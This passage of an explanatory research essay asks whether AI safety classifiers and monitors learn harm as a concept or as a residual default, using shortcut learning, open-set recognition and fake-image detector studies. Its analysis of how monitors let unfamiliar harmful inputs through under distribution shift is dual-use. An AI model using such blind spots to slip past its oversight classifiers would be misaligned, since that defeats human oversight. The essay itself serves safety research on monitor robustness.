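# Do safety classifiers learn harm as a concept or as a residual default?

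## What it means to learn harm and what it means to learn a default

A safety classifier is any system that labels a request, a reply or an action as safe or unsafe. A guard model is a language model trained to read a prompt or conversation and return one of these labels. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A monitor is a classifier that watches a deployed model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags problems. A chat model that decides for itself whether to refuse a request is also a safety classifier, because it sorts requests into two classes.

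A classifier can sort text into two classes by learning to recognize only one of them. One classifier may have learned what harmful text looks like and let everything else through, while another has learned what ordinary safe text looks like and flags the rest. The residual class, or default, is the class a classifier assigns when it finds no evidence for the other. The two classifiers are like a doorman with a list of barred guests and a doorman with a list of invited guests. The doormen make the same decisions when every arrival is on one of the lists, but the first admits a stranger and the second turns the stranger away.

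### How a classifier learns from labels

A two-class classifier gives each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. It learns how to score inputs from labeled examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took prompts from a public collection of conversations, had a language model write replies at a chosen level of harmful intent, and had a second model grade how harmful each reply actually was. They used the grades to label 85,164 conversations as safe or unsafe, then trained guard models on them.

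Training adjusts the classifier's weights in many small steps to reduce a penalty called the loss, usually cross-entropy. If p is the classifier's score, read as the probability of "unsafe", the loss is −ln p for an unsafe example and −ln(1 − p) for a safe one. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The loss depends only on the scores of the training examples, so two rules that give those examples the same scores have the same loss, even if they score other inputs very differently.

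Developers usually hold back part of the labelled data for testing. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its examples, but it does not reveal which rule the classifier follows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that separates pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules fit the pictures. The network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, since every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The held-back pictures had the same regularities, so all three rules pass the test. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for it.

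Moving the shapes is a distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the inputs it receives later. Inputs that differ from the training data in some relevant way are out-of-distribution (OOD). Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict pneumonia.

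The problem in the stars and moons example is also common in real systems. The same training procedure can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. Safety classifiers have the problem too. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar data and lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data.

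### Four rules that fit the same labels

A safety classifier with high test accuracy could be following any of four kinds of rule.

A safety classifier may learn to recognise harm. It then labels an input unsafe when it finds enough of the features that the harmful training examples share, such as instructions for making a weapon, and safe is the residual class. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) describes a similar case in image forensics, a fake-image detector whose "real" class had become a "sink" for anything without the traces of the training fakes. This probably happened because spotting those traces was enough to cut the training error.

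A safety classifier may learn to recognise safe content, which makes harm the residual class. A classifier for a bank's assistant, trained on thousands of ordinary questions about accounts, could work this way. Its output for "unsafe" would be high when safe content is missing, and networks can compute such an absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. In the paper's construction, the neuron has a negative weight from whichever neuron detects the concept, and a positive input from elsewhere keeps it active when the concept is absent. In an image-recognition example, part of the evidence for "Irish setter" is the absence of snouts that belong to other breeds. A safety classifier of this kind would have the same two parts, with safe content as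 the concept.

A classifier may hold evidence for both classes, but ordinary training does not require it to. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once a few features confidently fit most of the examples, the loss on those examples flattens out and leaves little signal for learning anything else. They tested generative classifiers, which learn a model of the whole input for each class and then pick the class under which a new input is most probable. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 32.2% under standard training to 79.4%. The gain was smaller on CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments labelled for toxicity, where worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4% and accuracy on familiar data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

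Or the classifier may follow a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with harm, such as phrasing or format. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier could correctly label a text benign just by recognizing the format of an Enron email. A classifier that Fomin trained only to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

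The question of whether safety classifiers learn harm as a concept or as a residual default concerns only the first two rules, recognising harm and recognising safe content. A classifier that recognises harm lets unfamiliar harm through, while one that recognises safe content raises false alarms over unfamiliar harmless inputs. Real classifiers can also mix the rules. For example, a classifier that looks for the role-play phrasing typical of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and passes everything without it combines a shortcut with a safe default.

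### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier computes

score = sigmoid(b + evidence), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The evidence is the sum of the contributions from the learned features that the input triggers, positive for features of harm and negative for features of safe content. The bias, b, is the same for every input. An input that triggers no learned feature has zero evidence, so its score is sigmoid(b), which is 0.05 if b = −3, 0.50 if b = 0 and 0.95 if b = +3.

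Now take training data in which every harmful example triggers one harm feature and every safe example triggers one safe feature. Three quite different classifiers give identical scores on all of it:

| What the classifier recognises | b | Harm feature adds | Safe feature adds | Familiar harmful input | Familiar safe input | Input that triggers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −3 | +6 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
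| Safe content | +3 | 0 | −6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The loss is about 0.049 per example in every row, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish the classifiers. A shortcut classifier could also match their loss if the +6 were attached to a phrase that happened to occur in every harmful example.

Something other than the loss on the examples must therefore determine which of these rules the classifier learns. Many training procedures add a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 36 for each of the one-sided classifiers and 3² + 3² = 18 for the two-sided one, so with everything else equal the penalty favours using evidence for both classes. But a classifier can do this only if both classes have a feature to learn. If the safe examples have nothing in common, it can only fit the data with a harm feature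 and a negative b.

The proportion of harmful labels also matters. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, outputs often drift towards the best constant guess. If one training example in twenty were harmful, that guess would be 0.05, which corresponds to b close to −3.

The bias alone does not determine the default, because the label also depends on the threshold developers choose. Feng and colleagues describe setting it so that only 1% of familiar safe conversations score above it. Suppose this puts the threshold at 0.20. The two-sided classifier in the table gives a score of 0.50 to every input that triggers nothing, so it would flag them all, and its default would be harm even though its b is zero.

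### What each rule predicts

Operationally, a concept of harm is a rule that flags unfamiliar harmful inputs and passes harmless ones that resemble them. A classifier that recognises harm may still fall well short of this. If its features are only the names of some explosives, it will miss most harm. Broader features miss less, and a classifier whose features captured whatever makes a request harmful would have the concept in full.

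Four kinds of test data can help show whether a classifier has learned harm or a default. An unfamiliar harmful input presents a known kind of harm in a form absent from training, such as a request for bomb-making instructions in Swahili when the training data were in English. An unfamiliar harmless input differs from the training data in the same way but is safe, like the safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. An unseen harm category is a kind of harm that the training data left out, such as encouragement of an eating disorder when the examples covered only weapons and fraud. A matched pair is a harmful and a harmless input that share wording or topic but differ in what makes one of them harmful, such as asking how to pick the lock on a neighbour's front door and asking how to pick the lock on one's own.

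The predictions below assume that the unfamiliar inputs trigger none of the features the classifier has learned, and that the threshold is 0.5.

| The classifier | Unfamiliar harmful input | Unfamiliar harmless input | Unseen harm category | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm; safe is the residual | Passes it (a miss) | Passes it (correct) | Passes it, unless it shares features with the harms in training | Flags both if its features lie in the shared wording or topic; separates them if the features track the harm itself |
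| Recognises safe content; harm is the residual | Flags it (correct) | Flags it (a false alarm) | Flags it, unless it looks like the safe training text | Flags both if the topic is absent from the safe training text; passes both if the shared wording is typical of that text |
| Holds evidence for both | Scores it near the middle, so a small change in the threshold decides | The same | Leans towards the class it resembles more | Separates them if the difference counts as evidence on either side |
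| Follows a shortcut | Flags it only if the harmful-side cue is present | The same, so false alarms depend on the cue | Catches it with the cue, misses it without | Gives both the same label when both carry the cue or both lack it |

A high catch rate on unfamiliar harmful inputs alone is weak evidence that a classifier has learned a concept of harm, because a classifier that flags everything unfamiliar would also catch them. Testing on harmless inputs that are unfamiliar in the same way distinguishes these explanations. Passing those harmless inputs is also weak evidence on its own, because a classifier that passes everything unfamiliar would do the same. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless inputs on the same topic then show whether the classifier has learned only which topics are dangerous.

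### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe inputs that it flags. The familiar test data of Feng and colleagues contain 784 unsafe and 2,160 safe conversations, so a guard model that flagged 588 of the unsafe ones and 22 of the safe ones would have a recall of 75% and an FPR of about 1%.

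AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores above a randomly chosen safe one. Chance is 0.5. One of Fomin's probes reached 0.996 when the training and test data came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. The probe therefore put 88 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, up from 4 in 1,000.

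However, AUROC does not show the direction of a default. Suppose a classifier, with its threshold still at 0.5, receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs, all unfamiliar and none of which triggers anything. If b = −3, it flags none of them, so recall and FPR are both 0%. If b = +3, it flags all 200, so both rates are 100%. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because every pair is tied. A paper that reported only recall would make the classifier with b = +3 look perfect, and one that reported only FPR would make the classifier with b = −3 look perfect.

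### Classifiers with a default by design

One-class learning draws a boundary around one class, using only examples of that class, and treats everything else as a remainder. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, give the example of monitoring a machine for faults. Measurements of normal running are easy to collect, but most possible faults have never happened. One standard method fits the smallest sphere that holds nearly all the normal measurements and rejects anything outside it.

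With only normal data, an engineer can estimate how often the classifier rejects a healthy machine, but estimating how often it accepts a broken one takes at least a few examples of faults. It is also hard to tell how tightly the boundary should fit, since there are data on only one side of it. Likewise, if safe text is treated as the normal data, a developer can measure the FPR from the safe examples but cannot measure recall.

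An ordinary two-class classifier must assign every input to one of its two classes, even if the input belongs to neither. In Khan and Madden's example, a classifier that sorts fruit from vegetables has to label a cat as one or the other. Open-set recognition is classification in which test inputs may belong to classes absent from training, and a suitable system can reject the cat as unknown.

Low confidence is not a dependable warning in such cases. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a standard classifier that separates bicycles from airplanes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side is classified as an airplane, however far away it lies, and confidence grows with distance from the boundary. The classifier can therefore assign the airplane label with high confidence to an object that looks like neither. Researchers quantify this problem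 as open space risk, the proportion of the region assigned to a class that lies far from any training example. Open-set methods try to keep both this risk and the ordinary training error low. In a one-sided safety classifier, the residual class has the unlimited region.

Feng and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They pair a guard model, which classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe, with a separate detector that checks whether the conversation resembles the training data. The detector can flag a conversation as unfamiliar, whereas a two-label classifier on its own can only label it safe or unsafe.

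### Quine on complements

The philosopher W. V. Quine's 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" gives a reason why people can generalise from examples of a class but not from examples of its complement. The essay starts from a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of the second statement. If instances support a generalisation, the leaf is evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd.

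Quine's answer borrows a term from Nelson Goodman, who called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones. "Green" is projectible, unlike Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the later ones to be blue. Quine argues that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible, a point that the lecture handout *Natural kinds* (2016) sets out step by step. "Raven" and "black" are projectible, but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not, so the green leaf does not confirm that all ravens are black. The difference rests on similarity, since ravens resemble one another in many ways, whereas non-ravens include leaves, shoes and thunderstorms.

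Philosophers still dispute this. Hempel accepted that the leaf is evidence, and many who analyse the puzzle with probabilities hold that it is very weak evidence. Machine learning needs only a weaker claim, that the members of a complement may share no feature for training to find. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), written from the standpoint of AI, proposes to avoid the philosophical dispute by having a robot form its hypotheses in a restricted language, where a statement about ravens does not automatically come with its counterpart about non-ravens.

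This problem arises in practice in systems that find people in images. According to the survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), people can appear anywhere from jungles to spaceships, which makes it almost impossible to model the images without people. Several methods therefore model only the positive class and treat anything far enough from it as negative.

A safety classifier could learn either class as the default, depending on which class has shared features in the data that the developers collected. Both safe and harmful text are varied. Safe text includes recipes, tax questions, love poems and bug reports, which may share nothing except that they are harmless, and this seems to favour learning to recognise harm. But a phishing email and a message that encourages self-harm also have little wording in common. They are united by their effect on people, which a classifier cannot read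 directly from the wording. For the bank's assistant, the safe class is clearly the narrower one, while "everything else" covers fraud, nonsense and requests for a poem.

Quine's "need not" allows for exceptions, and some complements are easy to learn. "Not an apple" is a poor description of things in general, but in a crate that holds only apples and pears, it picks out the pears. Training sets are often limited in a similar way. If the safe examples all come from office emails and trivia questions, a classifier can learn what those look like, because the safe class then has common features that harmless text in general lacks.

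## Fake-image detectors that call unfamiliar fakes real

A fake-image detector sorts images into real photographs and images made by a generative model. In the comparison with safety classifiers, "fake" corresponds to "unsafe", and a generator missing from the training data to an unfamiliar harm. The labels are more certain than those for harmful text, because anyone who runs a generator knows that every output is fake. In 2023, Ojha and colleagues used this setting to measure which class a detector used as its default.

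### A detector trained on one generator

An earlier team had trained the detector, a standard image-recognition network (ResNet-50), on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its output. The team had also randomly blurred and compressed training images, which helped the detector recognize fakes from other GANs.

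Ojha and colleagues tested the detector on fakes from other generators, pairing each generator's fakes with an equal number of real images. The generators included two GANs, CycleGAN and GauGAN, and two diffusion models, LDM and Guided, which make an image by removing noise step by step. They also included a small open-source version of DALL-E, OpenAI's early image generator.

| Generator | Type | Real images labelled real | Fakes labelled fake |
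|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.64% | 62.91% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.40% | 59.10% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 99.61% | 3.05% |
| Guided | Diffusion | 99.14% | 4.67% |
| DALL-E | Autoregressive | 99.61% | 4.90% |

On the last three, the detector labelled nearly everything real, which gave it an average accuracy of about 52%. Guessing would give similar accuracy but would get half of each class wrong. The real images in the LDM and DALL-E tests came from a broad web collection, whereas the training photographs showed only 20 kinds of object, so these tests included unfamiliar real images as well as unfamiliar fakes. The detector labelled nearly all of both real. Of the four possible rules, this fits the one that recognises the flagged class and lets everything else through.

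Changing the detector's threshold would not have fixed the problem. Ojha and colleagues also tested it with the best threshold for each test set, chosen using the test images themselves. On the LDM test set, it then caught 74.6% of the fakes but labelled only 51.7% of the real images correctly, so its scores only weakly separated diffusion fakes from real images.

### How "real" became a sink

Ojha and colleagues examined how the network represented the images by plotting the activations from its second-to-last layer with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. They plotted ProGAN fakes, the photographs used to train ProGAN, LDM fakes, and the real images used to train LDM. The ProGAN fakes formed a tight, separate cluster, while the other three groups merged into a single looser one, the "sink". The merging is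 better evidence than the looseness because t-SNE does not reliably preserve how spread out a cluster is.

The frequency spectra suggest that the network had learned to detect a distinct, regular pattern in GAN images. For each source, the researchers subtracted a blurred copy of each image to leave the fine detail, averaged the result over 2,000 images and computed its Fourier transform, which shows how strongly patterns repeat at each spacing. StarGAN and CycleGAN fakes had the regular pattern. Many GANs create a faint checkerboard when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. The diffusion fakes lacked the pattern, and their spectra looked much like those of real images.

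Ojha and colleagues infer that the network relied on this checkerboard, which was enough to fit the training data. Results from a second detector, trained on the spectra of CycleGAN images, make this more plausible. It caught all the CycleGAN and StarGAN fakes, whose spectra share a grid pattern, but at most 3.9% of the fakes in any other test set. It labelled 99.6% of real images correctly.

The detectors could probably have learned other differences between real and fake images. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) blurred images, shrank them or reduced them to outlines, then trained new classifiers on the results. Nearly all the classifiers still beat chance, and one was right about two-thirds of the time on handwritten digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. However, the fake digits in training and testing came from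 the same generator, so this result does not establish that different generators share these broader flaws.

Training on fakes from a second generator did not stop the detector from calling unfamiliar fakes real. When Ojha and colleagues trained the network on both ProGAN and LDM fakes, it did well on those two but still poorly on others, such as DALL-E.

### Classifying with frozen features

To fix this, they took CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and froze its weights so that the network could not learn its own features for the task. CLIP turns each image into 768 numbers. One version of the detector compares these numbers with those of every training image and copies the label of the nearest neighbours. The other uses a single trained linear layer that takes the numbers as input. The training fakes still came only from ProGAN.

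Average accuracy on unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators rose from 53–58% to 82–84% with nearest neighbours and to about 82% with the linear layer. Over all the test sets, a vote among the nine nearest neighbours caught 76.0% of fakes, up from 30.2%, but false alarms on real images also rose, from 0.5% to 7.4%. The gain was uneven, with 90.2% of standard LDM fakes caught but only 48.8% of Guided ones.

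Freezing the weights was essential. When the researchers trained all of CLIP on the same real-or-fake task, it caught only 3.9% of the LDM fakes. Frozen networks trained only to classify objects in ImageNet photographs did much worse than frozen CLIP, so the choice of features mattered too.

This remedy worked less well on harder test images. Chameleon is a benchmark of web images whose fakes people had mistaken for photographs. In results collected in *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), the CLIP detector trained on ProGAN fakes caught 3.2% of Chameleon's fakes and labelled 97.8% of its photographs correctly. The same method trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model, caught 75.0% of the fakes but labelled only 41.1% of the photographs correctly. Changing the training fakes reversed which class the detector favoured on unfamiliar images.

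### Detectors also learn features of real images

The sink explanation suggests that the original detector learned almost nothing about photographs. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, complicate this by splitting a detector's score into evidence for each class. The last layer of a typical detector computes

score = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b),

where each h is the strength of a feature and each w is its weight. The features first pass through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no h is negative. A feature with a positive weight can therefore only push an image towards "fake", and a feature with a negative weight can only push it towards "real". The sum of the positive terms is the fake score, and the sum of the negative terms is the real score.

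The real score was not close to zero, so photographs were not purely a remainder. But some of what contributed to the score had nothing to do with being a photograph. Many training photographs came from LSUN, a collection whose creators had compressed the images with WEBP and then saved them as PNG files. The compression left traces that the training fakes lacked. Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN photographs and one without, then compressed the test fakes with WEBP. As compression increased, the first detector became much worse at separating fakes from real images, while the second was less affected.

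Fine detail can also lead a detector to call a fake real. The Corvi detector, trained on LDM fakes, does badly on fakes from FLUX, a newer model that also generates images in a compressed form and expands them with an autoencoder. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 photographs through both models' autoencoders, producing pairs of fakes with the same content. Corvi often gave the FLUX versions a much weaker fake score and a stronger real score. It had probably learned to treat sharp detail as a sign of a photograph, because LDM's autoencoder blurs small details such as lettering. FLUX's autoencoder reproduces them better.

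The ProGAN training set used in the 2023 study also takes its photographs from LSUN. Rajan and Lee trained a ResNet-50 on this set using a somewhat different procedure, and WEBP compression again helped fakes pass as real. The diffusion fakes in the 2023 study may have passed as real because they lacked GAN traces, because they contained something the detector associated with photographs, or both. The labels alone are not enough to tell which.

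### Retraining with non-negative weights

Rajan and Lee argue that a detector should call an image fake if and only if it contains traces of a generator. They first train a detector in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer. They reset that layer's weights to zero and retrain them on the same data, setting any negative weight to zero after each step. The features and weights are then never negative, so nothing in an image can lower its score below sigmoid(b), where b is the layer's bias. An image with no recognised traces of a generator gets that minimum score, so "real" is the residual class by construction.

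They applied this to Corvi and to a second detector, Rajan, whose training fakes were made by passing photographs through LDM's autoencoder. The results below are average precision, which measures how consistently fakes score above real images. A score of 100 means every fake scored above every real image. Random scoring would give about 34 in the first two rows and about 5 in the last, which has 300 fakes and 6,000 real images.

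| Test fakes | Corvi | Corvi, retrained | Rajan | Rajan, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 57.25 | 99.33 | 80.64 | 90.50 |
| aMUSEd | 89.18 | 99.80 | 87.20 | 98.11 |
| Photographs with about half the pixels regenerated | 6.13 | 97.48 | 49.69 | 99.66 |

The FLUX result matters most for the question of defaults. Retraining changed only the last layer and added no FLUX images, so Corvi's features must already have contained enough information to rank FLUX fakes as more likely to be fake than photographs. Corvi missed them largely because evidence for "real" outweighed evidence for "fake". So when a classifier misses an unfamiliar input, that doesn't prove it detected nothing there.

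Average precision measures only how well a detector ranks images, but accuracy at a fixed threshold improved too. On VQDM, another latent diffusion model with a different design, Corvi's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 99.0%.

The last row of the table needs more caution. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that when part of an image is regenerated (*inpainting*), general-purpose detectors fail to locate that part and instead respond to traces that the autoencoder leaves across the whole image. The retrained detectors may be doing the same, in which case they would identify edited files without necessarily recognising the edit.

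Rajan and Lee also tested unfamiliar real images, including video-game scenes, cubist paintings and pop art. The retrained Corvi and Rajan detectors gave them low scores, as expected of detectors that default to "real". But the retrained ProGAN detector's accuracy fell from over 99.8% to 86.75% on two test sets whose real images came from *Grand Theft Auto* games, because some patterns it associated with fakes also occur in game graphics.

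Positive weights can also hide evidence about real images. When the researchers applied the constraint to the whole network during training, accuracy on real images fell. They suspect that earlier layers can turn the absence of WEBP traces into a feature, which then gets a positive weight. Hesse and colleagues describe neurons that encode an absence in the same way.

### Making "fake" the residual class

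Dhakal and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, in which a detector draws a tight boundary around photographs and calls everything outside it fake. They reason that photographs change slowly, while new generators appear all the time.

Their method, SimLBR, uses frozen features from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. During training it takes the features R of a photograph and F of a fake and blends them:

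L = αR + (1 − α)F, with α drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.8.

A small network then learns to label the blend L as fake and the unblended photograph as real. At α = 0.8, four-fifths of the blend comes from a photograph, but the correct label is still "fake". The network therefore has to detect weak traces of a generator as well as strong ones, so it has to place its boundary close to the photographs. But the blends all lie between photographs and the training fakes, so the loss does not fix the boundary in other directions, where fakes from a new generator might lie.

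The Chameleon results, with and without blending, depend heavily on the training fakes:

| Training fakes | Blending | Chameleon fakes caught | Chameleon photographs labelled real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | No | 7.24% | 99.03% |
| ProGAN | Yes | 75.80% | 90.74% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | 89.03% | 86.86% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | 92.96% | 80.06% |

With ProGAN fakes, blending removed most of the sink but raised false alarms from about 1% to 9%. With Stable Diffusion fakes, the detector caught four more of every hundred fakes but wrongly flagged seven more of every hundred photographs, so overall accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.6%. Blending helped little with features from DINOv2, the older version of the image model. A ProGAN-trained detector using these features caught 0.6% of Chameleon's fakes without blending and 4.1% with it.

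SimLBR, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 94.5% accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark of eight generators, against 86.9% for the best earlier detector. It came third on a second benchmark, of 16 generators, with 88.4%, though its accuracy varied less between generators than any other detector's. Dhakal and colleagues also tried learning the boundary from photographs alone, as some text classifiers do with safe text. This did substantially worse, which they attribute to modern fakes lying too close to photographs for such a boundary to exclude them.

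Labelling blends as fake could raise recall just by making the detector flag more of everything. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, tested this by setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of held-out photographs. With the same network and 10,000 Stable Diffusion fakes, blending raised recall from 80.3% to 83.8% on GenImage, from 73.2% to 81.1% on Chameleon and from 78.4% to 81.3% on Synthbuster, a benchmark of nine newer generators. Blending therefore modestly improves how well the detector ranks fakes above real photographs. Pandey did not repeat the ProGAN experiment, where the original gain was far larger.

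Pandey also blurred the photographs. SimLBR flagged only 3.7% to 6.4% of them as fake at the same thresholds, so the "fake" class, which Dhakal and colleagues designed as a sink, does not collect every unusual image. But blur is a mild change, and other unfamiliar photographs can be flagged more often, as with the 20% false alarms on Chameleon in the original paper.

Pandey found that all 14,863 photographs in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 fakes is, so a detector could sort the images by width alone. SimLBR resizes every image to a fixed square and barely uses this shortcut. When Pandey gave the fakes the same dimensions as the photographs, SimLBR's recall fell from 84.0% to 75.8%, but most of the loss came from the extra resizing and compression.

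### Known generators and unknown ones

The two remedies make opposite classes the default because they address different tasks. Rajan and Lee want to detect images from a known family of generators, even after compression or an upgrade within the family. If an image lacks the family's traces, they conclude only that it did not come from that family, so they do not count it as a failure if a fake from an entirely different kind of generator passes. Dhakal and colleagues want to detect fakes from generators that do not exist yet. To do this, they accept more false alarms and assume that photographs will stay much the same.

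Traces of a known generator can be extremely specific. Passing an image through an autoencoder changes it very little if the same autoencoder produced it. Using this test with the exact autoencoder, Pandey caught 94–100% of fakes from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false positive rate, but only 7–42% with near-identical versions of the autoencoder.

Pandey tested SimLBR but not the retrained detectors of Rajan and Lee. The closest substitute was a probe on DINOv3 features that learned to separate photographs from copies passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, much as the Rajan detector did. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 81.0% of GenImage fakes, while SimLBR trained on 10,000 fakes caught 83.8%. The gap was wider on Synthbuster (70.1% against 81.3%) and Chameleon (63.0% against 81.1%). These results favour SimLBR on less familiar fakes, but they do not test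 the two defaults against each other because the probe's weights could be negative.

A large frozen model may also already be familiar with generators that count as "unseen" for the detector built on it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, built a detector without using any training images. They scored each image by whether its features were closer to the phrase "an AI-generated image" or to "a real image". Averaged over 24 test sets, the AUROC was 0.557 with CLIP but 0.957 with PE-Core, a newer model of the same general kind. One explanation they offer is that newer models' original training data included more AI-generated images. If so, frozen features succeed partly because the model was already trained on fakes, and a detector trained on one generator may benefit from the model's earlier exposure to many.

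Detectors still label most fakes that circulate online as real. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 generated or edited images from news stories, fact-checks and social media, along with 638 photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught between 15.5% and 37.7% of the fakes. One of them, PE-518, had averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight other benchmarks, but here it flagged 22.8% of the fakes and 1.7% of the photographs, the pattern a "real" default would produce. Another, PGC, flagged 15.5% of the fakes and 14.6% of the photographs, so it hardly distinguished the two. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image would be of limited help, because all ten detectors were also worse at ranking fakes above photographs than on the other benchmarks. In *REALIS* (2026), the average AUROC of off-the-shelf detectors fell from 0.72 to 0.54 once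 the images were distorted.

General-purpose models that process both images and text did better in Yu and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs. These models can use knowledge of the event shown as well as traces in the image. Kimi K3, for example, correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire.

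## Image classifiers shown categories they were not trained on

A fake-image detector whose "real" class has become a sink labels any image "real" if it lacks the traces the detector learned. Classifiers trained to sort photographs into categories such as dogs, birds and frogs have a similar problem with a raccoon, which belongs to none of them. Researchers have examined what happens to these networks' learned features in such cases, and what the networks output when most of those features are missing. Their results suggest that a safety classifier could let unfamiliar harm through even if it had learned features of both harmful and harmless content.

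### The open-set problem

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. Its example is a dog classifier trained on pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. The classifier has a flat boundary, like the classifier of bicycles and airplanes described earlier, so it labels a raccoon "dog" if the raccoon falls on the dog side.

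Their formula for open space risk compares two volumes. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier assigns the label "dog" and 0 elsewhere. Let S be a large ball that contains all the dog examples, and O the part of it that is far from any known example. The risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

the fraction of the dog region that is open space.

Suppose each image is a single number, S runs from −10 to 10, and the dogs lie between 0 and 2. A classifier that labels everything above 0 a dog has a dog region of length 10, of which 8 is open space, so its risk is 0.8. If S ran from −1,000 to 1,000, the risk would be 0.998. Scheirer and colleagues add a second boundary above the dogs. If it is at 3, the dog region has length 3 and the risk is one third, however large S is.

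"Toward Open Set Recognition" defines open-set recognition as finding the classifier f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f). R_O is the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from the training data, R_E is the error on the training data, and λ sets the weight of R_E. Ordinary training minimises only R_E.

This definition penalises only the open space given to the class of interest, because developers can usually collect good examples of that class but not of everything else. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way", which is close to Quine's point about complements. In a safety classifier, the penalty pushes unfamiliar text into "safe" if harm is the class of interest, and into "unsafe" if safe content is. The choice of class therefore decides the default, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either choice.

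### Missing features rather than new ones

The last layer of a deep network gives each category k a score called a logit,

logit_k = w_k1 z_1 + w_k2 z_2 + …,

where each z is the activation of a learned feature and each w is the weight that category k gives it. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. One simple novelty detector takes the largest logit and treats the image as novel if that logit is low. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that this works about as well as much more elaborate methods, provided that the classifier is a good one. Across standard benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on familiar categories had a correlation of 0.95 with its ability to detect novel ones.

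*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why getting better at recognising familiar objects makes a network better at detecting unfamiliar ones. It suggests that detection depends mainly on the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all on the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on dogs and trains might have features for fur, snouts and rails. A sofa activates few of them, so every logit is low, even if the network has no feature for upholstery.

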